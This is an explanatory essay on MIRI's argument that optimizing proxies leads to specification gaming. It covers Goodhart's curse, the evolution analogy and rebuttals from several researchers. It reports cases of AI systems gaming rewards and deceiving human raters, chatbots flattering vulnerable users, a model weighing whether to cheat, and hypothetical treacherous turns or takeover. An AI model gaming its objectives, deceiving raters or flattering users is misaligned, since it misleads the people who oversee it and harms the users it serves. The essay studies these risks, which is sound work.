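# Yudkowsky and MIRI on specification gaming as a general feature of optimization

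## What is specification gaming, and how does Goodhart's law make it a general claim?

Specification gaming is behaviour in which an AI system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. Many researchers also call it reward hacking. In the best-known case, from 2016, the AI company OpenAI trained a program to play the racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for completing the course, and the engineers assumed that a high score would mean a finished race. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei report in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that the program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they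 reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

In another OpenAI experiment, the score came from the judgement of people who watched through a camera as a robot tried to grasp a ball. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the robot learned to hold its claw between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the image as visual cues.

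Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, gathered about 60 such cases at the AI laboratory DeepMind. In one, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of stacking the blocks, the arm flipped the red one over. They blame the task description rather than the learning algorithm, which worked as intended. They add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, so a small error in the specification can matter more as algorithms improve.

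Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take that thought much further. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. They hold that people should expect specification gaming wherever something optimizes hard for a proxy for what they want, not just in early game-playing programs. The main texts are Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone, and his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

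Optimization here means any process that searches among many options and keeps those that score higher. Examples include natural selection and gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its numbers in the direction that improves its score. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want. Rogero (2026) gives MIRI's current version of the claim in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. Its examples of proxies are user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and passed unit tests, which stand in for working code. Such measures track human aims incompletely, so AIs learn high-scoring strategies that nobody wanted. Most of Rogero's evidence concerns cheating by recent language-model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a code editor. But Rogero also argues that the problem can arise without reinforcement learning, and cites image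 classifiers that learned to spot pneumonia partly by recognising scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common. These classifiers did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

Alignment researchers distinguish outer alignment from inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what people want. Inner alignment means that the trained system pursues that objective, rather than something that only coincided with it during training. The boat is an outer failure because the program pursued the score, which was the wrong objective. An inner failure would be an agent that is rewarded for reaching a coin, always finds the coin at the far end of the level, and learns only to run to the far end. Goodhart's law applies mainly to outer failures.

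The terms "Goodhart" and "specification gaming" don't appear in *AGI Ruin* or in the edited version on MIRI's site. Both versions contain the reasoning in other words, but readers have to go to an older text for the mechanism.

### Goodhart's curse

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." IBM once paid programmers per line of code, which encouraged them to write more lines and made the line count a worse measure of their productivity. In *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, Yudkowsky adds a claim about search by combining Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, a result from decision analysis.

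Each option has a true value V and a proxy score U, and its error is U minus V. Even if the errors average out to zero over all the options, the option with the highest U will have a positive error on average. An option can reach the top because it is good or because its error raises its score, and the winner has usually had some of both. Similarly, if every bidder in an auction makes an honest but noisy estimate of what an item is worth, the winner has probably overestimated. This happens without anyone intending it, because selecting for high U also favors options whose U exceeds V.

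To see how large the effect is, suppose V and the error are independent, each with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and U is their sum.

| Options searched | Expected U of the winner | Expected V of the winner | Expected V of the truly best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

V and the error contribute equally to the spread of U, so on average half of any high score is true value and half is error. The curse is the gap between the winner's proxy score and its true value, which grows from 1.1 to 3.4 as the search widens. But the winner's true value also grows, and at every search size it is about 71 percent of the highest true value available. Someone who chose by this proxy would be disappointed every time but would still do better by searching more.

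In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky credits the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant with the observation that, in the normal case, picking the option with the highest proxy value is still the best strategy. He also admits that nobody has yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse. So even if optimizing a proxy selects for error, we need a further premise about what the errors are like to conclude that it ends badly.

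Choosing the option with the highest estimate can go wrong simply because some estimates have larger errors than others. Yudkowsky gives an example in which five options are each worth $10, with estimates that are off by about $2, and five others are each worth minus $20, with estimates that are off by about $100. All ten estimates are unbiased, but the highest one belongs to a bad option about nine times in ten, because only the very uncertain estimates can come out far too high. A careful chooser would discount the uncertain estimates, as "The Optimizer's Curse" proposes. Yudkowsky replies that the discount depends on further estimates of how uncertain each figure is, and that a wide enough search will find the flaws in those too.

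The premise also holds when the error has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values, though rare, are far more common than under a bell curve. If the error has heavy tails and V does not, an enormous U most likely comes from an enormous error and an ordinary V, and as the search widens, the winner's true value falls back towards the average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works this out for the training of language models. Developers first train such a model to predict human-written text, which is called pretraining. They then often train it by RL against a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human ratings, and add a penalty for straying far from the original model. The paper proves that with light-tailed error, loosening the penalty lets true utility rise without limit. With heavy-tailed error, some policies (rules for choosing what to do) earn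 arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. When Kwa and colleagues measured existing reward models, the tails looked light. This counts against the worst version of the curse for those models, but they warn that heavy tails are widespread elsewhere and that future sources of reward may have them.

The last way to supply the premise is a proxy that tracks V well in ordinary conditions and breaks down at extremes. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives this its own place among four ways in which a proxy can fail:

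- Regressional: choosing a high proxy also chooses a high error, as the tallest person around is probably not the best basketball player.
- Extremal: where the proxy is extreme, the world may differ from the one in which people saw the correlation, and the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: the proxy goes along with the goal without producing it, so pushing up the proxy does nothing for the goal, as practising basketball makes nobody taller.
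- Adversarial: someone with other aims knows the proxy and arranges to score well on it, as when aspiring players lie about their height.

The table above shows pure regressional Goodhart, which Garrabrant calls by far the most benign of the four kinds. The extremal kind supplies the missing premise most directly. In his example, U and V follow correlated normal distributions as before, but only points within a certain large distance of the centre can exist. With a few samples, choosing the point with the highest U also raises V. With enough samples, the chosen point lies on the boundary, farthest out along the U axis, where V is only average. The correlation is unchanged, but the boundary now determines V at the chosen point. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) adds the everyday example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the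 instrument can withstand. The boat is probably an extremal case too, since points and progress go together in an ordinary race, but the lagoon is very different from one.

Causal and adversarial failures can be just as complete. If a teacher alters the marks, the marks stop measuring learning at any level of effort. Garrabrant also classifies the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it has the power to do otherwise, as adversarial.

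Yudkowsky expects specification gaming to get worse with capability, because a more powerful AI searches a larger space and finds smaller loopholes. One proposed fix is to have the AI treat its score as an estimate of human values and improve the estimate as it learns. He replies that the designers must still define what is being estimated. Suppose they define human values as whatever human brains most want, in some technical sense. A young AI, unsure what that is, heeds people who shout "stop". A mature AI scans a brain, concludes that heroin fits the definition, and has nothing more to learn from the shouting. It has lost the uncertainty that kept it cautious, but the definition is still wrong. The example assumes an AI that follows the letter of a definition even when it fully understands what people meant, and whether real training would produce such an AI is a separate question.

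### Reward signals and human raters

Items 18 to 20 of *AGI Ruin* apply the idea to the signals that developers train on. According to item 18, no reward signal is a reliable ground truth about whether an AI did the right thing, because some actions raise the signal by interfering with its source. If people hand out the reward, an AI can get it by pleasing them, but also by deceiving them, corrupting them or replacing them with something that gives reward more freely. The claw's deception was on a very small scale, but Yudkowsky concludes that "an AGI strongly optimizing on that signal will kill you."

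Yudkowsky generalizes this in item 19, arguing that nobody knows how to use rewards, sensory inputs or loss functions (the error scores that training drives down) to make a system care about particular things in the world rather than "relatively shallow functions of the sense data and reward." For example, he says, nobody knows a test on webcam images that would be passed only in worlds that are safe for the people outside the frame. He allows that a system's goals might point at the outside world by accident, as human goals partly do, but says developers have no method for making this happen.

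Item 20 concerns the people who judge AI outputs, whose mistakes are regular and predictable. A system that learns faithfully from their feedback also learns their mistakes, since the best prediction of what a rater will say includes the cases where the rater will be wrong. In the table above, the error was random noise, unrelated to anything else about an option, so it could do only limited harm. But when errors follow a pattern, a system can learn to cause them. Of the three items, this one seems the best supported, because it requires only that raters have blind spots and that the learner is good enough to find them.

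The lethal conclusions also depend on what the highest-scoring outcomes are like, and they apply to a system that really does push towards those outcomes. Yudkowsky does not claim that training reliably builds such a system, and in item 16 he argues that training on an objective does not produce a mind that pursues it. His argument is therefore a dilemma. If inner alignment fails, nobody knows what the system will pursue. If it succeeds, which is the case that items 18 to 20 address, the system pursues a signal that was never quite the right one.

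### How often, and under what conditions?

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested for the effect in small artificial environments such as grid mazes and branching trees. For each environment they drew a true reward at random, made a series of proxies by blending it with a second random reward, and trained on each proxy with increasing optimization pressure. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward fell at some point as the pressure rose. They call the effect "common (albeit not universal)". The exact figure depends on how far the proxies differed from the true reward, and real designers do not pick their errors at random, so it should not carry much weight. They also cite a theorem by Joar Skalse and colleagues that no proxy of any interest is guaranteed to be safe from hacking. The experiments add some idea of how often hacking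 happens, since the theorem only concerns whether it can.

Their account of why it happens is more useful. Each policy can be represented as a point inside a many-sided solid, according to how often it takes each action in each situation. The true reward and the proxy are two directions through the solid. If the angle between them is less than a right angle, moving in the proxy's direction from a point in the interior raises both. Eventually the path hits a wall and has to turn along it, and each such turn may lead away from the true reward.

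If the designers know an upper limit on the angle, they can stop training just before any true reward within that limit could begin to fall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this avoids the Goodhart drop, and in their experiments it did so every time. Stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the attainable reward on average, depending on the environment. So a general claim that optimizing a proxy must end in a fall is false, at least where someone can bound the proxy's error and is willing to stop. Yudkowsky would presumably question the bound. The guarantee fails if the bound is too small, and he thinks, roughly, that nobody has a trustworthy limit on how wrong a measure of human values might be.

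In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth asks when maximizing a proxy does harm. The paper starts from a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited and the proxy omits some of the world's many valuable features. In that model, maximizing the proxy eventually drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources still going to those features could go to ones the proxy includes. This alone doesn't show that the result is worse than before. To show that, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition called Compactness, which says roughly that no feasible direction of change can continue forever without true value dropping below any given level. Neth finds this condition too weak, because it yields harm only if the omitted features have far enough to fall, and too strong, because it excludes any scale of value with a limit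 on how bad things can get.

Neth offers two replacements. Minimal Balance holds when the best feasible world keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum, and it implies that maximizing the proxy misses the best outcome. Actual Balance, which is stronger, holds when some omitted feature is now above its minimum and letting it fall to the minimum would leave things worse than they are today, whatever else improved. Suppose only happiness and beauty matter, they count equally, and the proxy measures only happiness. In Neth's example, maximizing the proxy leads to 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. A world that began with 3 units of each falls from a total of 6 to 4.25, while one that began with 2 of each rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. So the better things already are in ways the proxy doesn't measure, the more there is to lose. These results concern the long run and don't show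 how much optimization it takes to get there.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, disputes a different step. Turner cares about his brother, surely imperfectly, and does not expect that becoming much more intelligent would lead him to ruin his brother's life. Yet if the curse applies to all imperfect values, it seemingly would. Turner explains that he would never rate a trillion plans by how good they look for his brother and carry out the winner, since he can see in advance that this procedure favours plans that look deceptively good. An agent may have imperfect values without searching for the plans those values misjudge most.

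This is a good objection to the curse as a universal law, and Yudkowsky's own entry allows for it. He lists "mild optimization", building systems that do not push their objective to the limit, as a direct way to address the problem, but warns that a system could also exploit a flawed definition of "mild". The remaining disagreement is about whether training powerful AI systems will tend to produce agents that search hard for the highest score, or agents that care about things more in the way Turner cares about his brother. Goodhart's law does not settle that, and Yudkowsky and Soares look for evidence in natural selection, the one optimization process that has already produced general intelligence.

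## What does human evolution add, and does it carry over to training AI?

Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, or success at passing on one's genes, including the copies that relatives carry. It shaped human ancestors for their whole history, yet hardly anyone today tries to maximize that fitness. People use contraception, and they have fewer children than they could for the sake of art, travel or a quiet life. In item 16 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky treats this as the one observed case of an optimization process producing general intelligence. He concludes that training hard on an exact objective does not produce a mind that keeps pursuing it when circumstances change.

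He argues that a search with limited resources keeps the first high-scoring solutions it finds. He expects those to be mechanisms that merely produce the right behaviour, because a mind that understands the target and aims at it is harder to find.

### Squirrels and sugar

"You Don't Get What You Train For", chapter 4 of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument. They work through two examples in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an entry in the book's online supplement.

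Squirrels need stored food to survive the winter. Among their ancestors, those with a slight urge to hide nuts survived a little more often, and over many generations the urge became a compulsion. In principle, a squirrel could instead hoard as part of a plan, because it wanted descendants and foresaw the winter. Such a squirrel would presumably do better, since a handful of studies suggest that real ones fail to recover more than 70 percent of the nuts they hide. But it would need a brain that understands winter, eating and mating and how they connect, and the ancestors of squirrels had to survive winters long before they could have had one. Selection acts on what an animal does, so a simple instinct that works will spread before a planning brain could evolve.

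The human taste for sugar has a similar history. To make people want nutritious food itself, selection would have had to find genes for a concept of health, knowledge of which flavours go with healthy foods, and a link from that knowledge to appetite. Connecting sweetness to an existing reward system was much easier. Sweetness correlated with nutrition, and nutrition with having children, so the shortcut worked until people learned to make foods sweeter than any fruit. Now the tastiest foods are bad for them. People even make sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. The book uses this example, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

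Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are in the same position as natural selection. Developers can't put a wish to help people directly into a network, so they reward outward signs of it, such as users' approval, and keep whatever internal mechanisms earn the reward. Those mechanisms might include some odd preference. Once the AI had more power than it had in training, the best way to satisfy that preference could have little to do with human flourishing, much as sucralose satisfies a taste for sugar without providing sugar's calories.

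In item 15, Yudkowsky adds that the separation can come late and all at once. By his account, farming arrived about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year burst of human progress and did not immediately break the link between people's drives and their fitness. Then contraception and much other technology arrived very quickly, people began to reflect on themselves more, and many of the conditions that had kept the drives useful failed together. He expects a sharp gain in an AI's abilities to do something similar, so good behaviour through most of its development would be weak evidence of how it will behave after that gain.

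### False beliefs and misdirected goals

In item 21, Yudkowsky argues that training corrects false beliefs but not a wrong goal that produces good behaviour in training. A false belief leads to false predictions, which lower the score, so gradient descent corrects the belief. Someone who mistakes a poisonous berry for a safe one may die. But someone who eats safe berries because they are sweet is as well fed as someone who eats them in order to have grandchildren, so nothing corrects the motive. There is also roughly one right answer about what the world is like, while many different goals fit the same good behaviour in training. He concludes, "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

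Yudkowsky gives a further reason in item 22. He holds that general intelligence has a relatively simple core, and that this is why a brain that evolved for ancestral life could get people to the Moon. He thinks alignment has no such core for gradient descent to find.

The asymmetry applies only to situations that training leaves out. If a goal causes bad behaviour during training, it lowers the score just as a false belief does, and developers can deliberately create situations that would bring out that behaviour. Yudkowsky worries that they cannot safely create the most important one, in which an AI has a real chance to overpower its makers.

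Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disputes much of the essay, agrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that training an AI to maximize reward does not generally make it want reward, and that an AI learns how the world works more robustly than it learns to be nice. But he finds Yudkowsky's reasoning about generalization too loose to support several further steps. He also sees no need for a drastic leap from low intelligence to high, because developers can keep training as intelligence gradually rises.

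### An exact objective and a flawed one

In item 16, fitness is an exact and very simple objective, yet optimizing for it still produces minds that want other things. Goodhart's curse applies only when the target is at least slightly wrong. The evolution argument is therefore about inner alignment, and either argument can fail without the other. With a flawless measure of what people want, there would be no error for Goodhart's curse to exploit, but a trained AI might still not care about the measure. The evolution argument would fail if training reliably instilled its objective, though items 18 to 20 would still apply. Yudkowsky has similarly said that a loss function that captured exactly what people want would make alignment easier, but still not easy.

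Contraception is not specification gaming in the strict sense, because people who use it score badly on fitness, whereas the CoastRunners boat scored very well on points. But if we take the brain's own reward as the score, contraception and sucralose both exploit a loophole, much as the boat did in the lagoon. Selection gave people rewards for sex and sweetness, which used to come with offspring and calories, and people found ways to get the rewards without the offspring or the calories.

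One of the supplement's AI examples is harder to classify. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that chatbots have acquired something like an instinct to flatter, which seriously harms users who are close to psychosis. But they also say that training often rewarded the flattery, so Goodhart's law would predict the same result even if inner alignment had worked perfectly.

### Did evolution fail?

Jacob Cannell denies that evolution failed. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he measures success by the number of gene copies, and by that count humans outscore a typical great ape species by a factor of more than 10,000. He would count it as a failure if a species grew clever and then died out because it lost interest in reproducing, but nobody has found the ruins of such a species. He also questions the history in item 15, because forerunners of the condom are at least 5,000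 years old and many premodern peoples knew of herbal contraceptives.

Commenters replied that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, not large populations as such. A gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more will spread to every member of a species, even if each copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less and the species then dies out. People plainly pass up chances to increase the share of their own genes. Cannell answered that humans are not a failure on any reasonable measure, so the choice between measures does not affect his point.

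Soares had already separated two claims that people in this dispute conflate. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, he first defends the modest claim that people do not literally optimize for fitness, and that they regularly trade it away. He argues that a true fitness maximizer would be delighted by an offer to kill it and rebuild its atoms into something that spreads its genes as effectively as possible. Most people love their children, but they would not love them less if the children somehow gave up having genomes.

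Soares's stronger claim, which he admits is more controversial, is that if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He argues that an optimizer with more options pushes towards extremes, where two goals that once went together differ most. Cannell's figures are some evidence against this claim, since human genes multiplied even though human drives drifted away from fitness. But the figures come from a period when nobody could have children without genomes, and Soares's claim is about what happens once options like that exist.

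*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that the usual story about sex and contraception misdescribes what selection did. If selection favoured particular drives, and people still have those drives, then the analogy suggests that AIs will mostly do what training selected them to do. This offers limited reassurance, because developers want an AI to do what they meant, and a drive can survive intact after it stops serving its original purpose, as the taste for sugar has.

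### Genomes and weights

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who puts the risk of doom at about 5 percent, accepts that human values differ from fitness. He thinks that the causes are peculiar to evolution. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he compares the two kinds of learner level by level:

| What the level does | In humans | In AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up how learning works | Genome | Training code |
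| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights (the network's adjustable numbers) |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of brain cells | Activations (the numbers computed for each input) |

Natural selection works on the genome, while gradient descent works directly on the weights. Selection could build a reward for sweetness, but it couldn't intervene when a particular person learned to love ice cream. It also couldn't tie rewards to fitness itself, because ancestral humans had no concept of fitness. Pope likens this to landing a plane at a chosen airport when you can control only the shape of its fuselage at takeoff.

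On this account, ancestral and modern humans are more like separate models trained with the same code on different data, because each generation learns afresh from the world it is born into. Such models usually differ from each other more than a single model's behavior differs between two settings, so treating ancestral and modern humans as one system before and after deployment makes generalization look worse than it is. Pope's lesson from the ice cream example is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions." He concedes that this is not easy, since developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward.

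Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains the late burst of human progress in a similar way. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve and its alignment does not keep up. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which evolution takes a single step. All that learning used to be lost when a person died. Once culture could pass on even one part in 10,000 of it, culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Pope thinks no sane developer would repeat these conditions, which would require building an inner learner whose reward did not depend on human values, giving it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and letting it run unsupervised.

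Alex Turner objects to item 16's phrase "the only case we know about". A reward system trains a general intelligence in every human childhood, which Turner thinks resembles AI training more closely than natural selection does. People do not simply come to value their own reward signals, so this evidence supports item 16's narrow claim. But childhood is also the only known way of producing human-compatible values, and he thinks researchers should study it first.

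Yudkowsky answered some of this in advance in item 15 of *AGI Ruin*. He predicts that readers will find reasons why the evolutionary case does not carry over, for example that gradient descent has "less of an information bottleneck". He says such readers give great weight to cases where no outer process produced a general intelligence, and little to the one case where it did. This is a fair warning against choosing analogies because they are comforting, but it doesn't answer Pope's argument, which offers an explanation of that one case. If the explanation is right, we can check whether its causes are present in AI training, and the fact that the failure happened once adds little.

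Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion from the bottleneck in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another entry in the supplement. They argue that what natural selection produced had to fit into a genome of about 750 megabytes, which is too small to hold a complete guide to lying, so genes that made people real friends were a simple way of making them look like good friends. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it has less need of that shortcut. Pope, however, sees no particular reason why evolution should favour simple solutions more than gradient descent does.

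They also caution readers against loose biological analogies. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that any method of growing a superintelligence, even one with no parallel in biology, will probably run into complications of some kind. That protects their conclusion from Pope's objections. But if the conclusion doesn't depend on the parallel, evolution is mainly an illustration, and the conclusion must rest on general reasoning about search and goals. Evidence from AI training bears on that reasoning much more directly than evolution does.

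### Selective breeding

Christiano proposes animal breeding as a better comparison, because developers shape training deliberately. A breeder can watch for unwanted traits and refuse to breed from animals that show them. If people had bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), he thinks the results would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly break down only far beyond current human abilities. This suggests that alignment would hold for a long stretch, though it doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence would be aligned. Christiano expects AIs to speed up alignment research well before they become catastrophically dangerous.

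The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a similar comparison with domestication in *The Selfish Machine?*. They argue that selection becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it, and that such agents can select for docility and obedience even in a ruthless market. They are responding to Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition will make AIs selfish, and do not address the separate argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. Their argument supports Christiano on what breeders can select for, but not on whether docile behaviour comes from docile goals. They also agree that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

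Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares appears to have published a direct answer to the breeding objection. The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 4* lists the difference between gradient descent and natural selection among the questions the chapter covers, but not breeding. They come closest to an answer when they say that humans play the role of natural selection in AI development, because humans push AIs to stumble upon structures that give the right outputs but don't know what those structures are. But breeders produced sheepdogs during the thousands of years when they knew nothing about genes.

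A member of MIRI's staff, giving a personal view in an online discussion, replied with the example of tigers. Tigers are bright orange, but they are still camouflaged because their prey cannot easily tell orange from green. Selection for camouflage acted only on what the prey could see, and AI developers can likewise select only on traits they know how to check. Breeders also start with an animal whose basic nature they already know, and they still produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

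The tiger example supports the claim that unobserved traits can vary freely, but not that they will turn out dangerous. How much it should worry developers depends on how many of the important traits they can observe. Developers have some advantages over breeders here. They can specify the response they want for billions of examples. A model trained on human text can also describe what its developers want, which no animal could do for a breeder. Pope counts this ability as a major difference from evolution.

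## Do language models escape the argument because they learn from human text?

The program that steered the CoastRunners boat had no concept of a race and had only the game's score to guide it. A language model has already learned to predict vast amounts of human text before reinforcement learning begins, so it can explain what words like "helpful", "honest" and "cheating" mean. Developers therefore only have to steer the model towards ideas it already has, rather than spell out everything they want in a score.

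Joe Carlsmith thinks learning from human text makes it more likely that human ideas will shape what AIs are motivated to do. He makes this point in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that he wrote before joining the AI company Anthropic. He adds that fairly basic training on human ratings was enough to make models behave well, and that the good behaviour mostly carries over to situations somewhat different from those in training.

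Zack Davis (2023) makes the case at more length in *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir, who argues much as Yudkowsky does. Simplicia points to SayCan, which uses a language model to turn requests such as "I spilled something; can you help?" into steps for a robot, such as finding a sponge and bringing it to the user. Her other example is a small network that learned addition modulo 59 (clock arithmetic with 59 hours) from 80 percent of the possible problems. Countless rules fit those problems and fail on the rest, but the network learned one that works on all of them. She says someone reasoning from theory alone would have given that almost no chance of happening. She also notes that when a language model stops resembling a person, for example by repeating one phrase forever, it stops being useful too. Its abilities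 fail along with its good aims, whereas Yudkowsky expects abilities to survive when good aims fail.

The objection is that language models understand what people want and that training can get them to act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly grant the first claim. In Doomimir's words, "The genie knows, but doesn't care," meaning that a model can understand what people want without being motivated to do it.

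### Predicting people and thinking like them

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues against the idea that a system trained on human text must end up thinking like a human, or no better than one. For example, suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash is a string of characters that an ordinary program can easily compute from a text, but in practice the text can't be recovered from the hash. Since the hash comes first on the page, a model predicting the page from left to right would have to recover the text from its hash.

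Human mistakes pose a similar problem, because a writer simply makes an error, while a predictor has to work out which error the writer will make. A predictor that then imitated the writer, as an actress would, could reproduce the errors without being error-prone itself. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting human text is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if systems trained to predict it thought as humans do.

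His critics accept that the task does not cap ability at human level. A commenter gives a more ordinary example, using chess records that list the winner before the moves. Given the start of a record that lists White as the winner, a good enough predictor might play White better than anyone whose games it learned from.

The inference that these models think in unhuman ways is weaker. Christiano, replying under the post, agreed that they are predictors, but asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting what a person would say. One could test this by asking a model to predict how a news story turns out, first directly and then by predicting a person's step-by-step reasoning about it. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. Christiano thought each method was better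 in some ways, and that copying human steps was more useful for most economically valuable work. A perfect predictor would not need to copy human steps, but he expected AI to transform the world long before its predictions were close to perfect.

The same discussion includes a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is in some sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. A program that wins a third of its games hasn't broken the encryption, so we can't infer anything about how it thinks from the difficulty of perfect play.

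Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, argues that we can infer little about a limited learner from an unlimited objective. Human brains also try to predict sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be as hard as anything a language model faces. A learner with limited resources has to economise. The most efficient way to predict someone's systematic errors may be to run the same faulty reasoning, and random errors are not worth the effort of predicting. Kulveit allows that limits could also push a model towards very unhuman methods. Yudkowsky's argument therefore does not settle how real models think, and even a model that thought strangely could act on human wishes.

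Doomimir tries to close that gap with a story about an alien actress. People capture an intelligent alien and force her to perform in a play. She can learn every line, but the obedience of her character would not reassure a director who fears she will rebel after the show. Simplicia replies that the alien had drives of her own before she learned the part. A commenter on the dialogue similarly objects that the story assumes a hidden agent inside the model, with goals separate from those of the characters it plays. The story shows that a performer's motives can differ from her character's, but to show that this will happen in language models, Yudkowsky and Soares need to explain where a model's own motives would come from.

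### Training for success

Part of their explanation is that it is hard, and probably impossible, to train a powerful system entirely on human words. In item 32 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that words trace only the surface of human thought and that no dataset contains the rest. He allows one exception, a system strong enough to contain inner intelligences that figure people out, but says it would no longer really be imitating human thought.

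Developers have gone beyond training models to imitate human text. In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares describes how a model writes out a long chain of reasoning about, say, a maths problem, and training reinforces the chains that reach the right answer. The reasoning doesn't have to resemble a person's. In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith showed an example in which an OpenAI model, deciding whether to cheat on a task, kept writing "they parted illusions" and referred to "disclaimed marinade". The more of a model's ability comes from this training, the less Christiano's point about copying human steps applies to it.

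Chapter 3 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about what such training produces. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers towards it, foresees obstacles and adapts to them, whether or not it has feelings. Training for success favours this kind of wanting because plans work in more situations than memorised rules do. In *The Road to Wanting*, they compare a driver who has memorised a list of turns with one who has learned the street map and can find a route between any two points.

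They also retell an experiment by the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre. A digger wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. Whenever Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, up to forty times. In another colony, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. Natural selection and training both reward this flexibility. Their AI example is OpenAI's o1, which was unexpectedly persistent in a computer-security exercise although OpenAI had trained it on general puzzles, not as a hacker.

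Soares had argued earlier in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that these wants need not include the task's own goal, just as human drives don't include fitness. One reply was that a system could reach long-term goals without its core parts wanting anything, if those parts only answered questions about which actions lead to which results.

The argument for expecting persistence seems good, especially for agents that must recover from their own mistakes. But it applies equally to an agent that keeps trying to do what its user meant. Chapter 3 explains why a model might pursue a goal persistently, and leaves open whether human ideas will determine that goal.

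### How narrow is the target?

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this objection in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier ...?*, another entry in the book's supplement. They say yes, "but this doesn't help much." They grant that human data makes ideas like kindness more prominent in a model, and that such ideas might get tangled up in whatever drives it. They compare this to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, instead of the works of Shakespeare, and correcting their typos. The odds improve astronomically, but the monkeys still won't produce the act.

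Unlike monkeys at typewriters, however, training doesn't select at random. Simplicia's network also had an enormous number of wrong rules available. The odds depend on how training chooses among goals, which we can't learn by counting the possible goals. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that addition modulo 59 is a far simpler target than human values.

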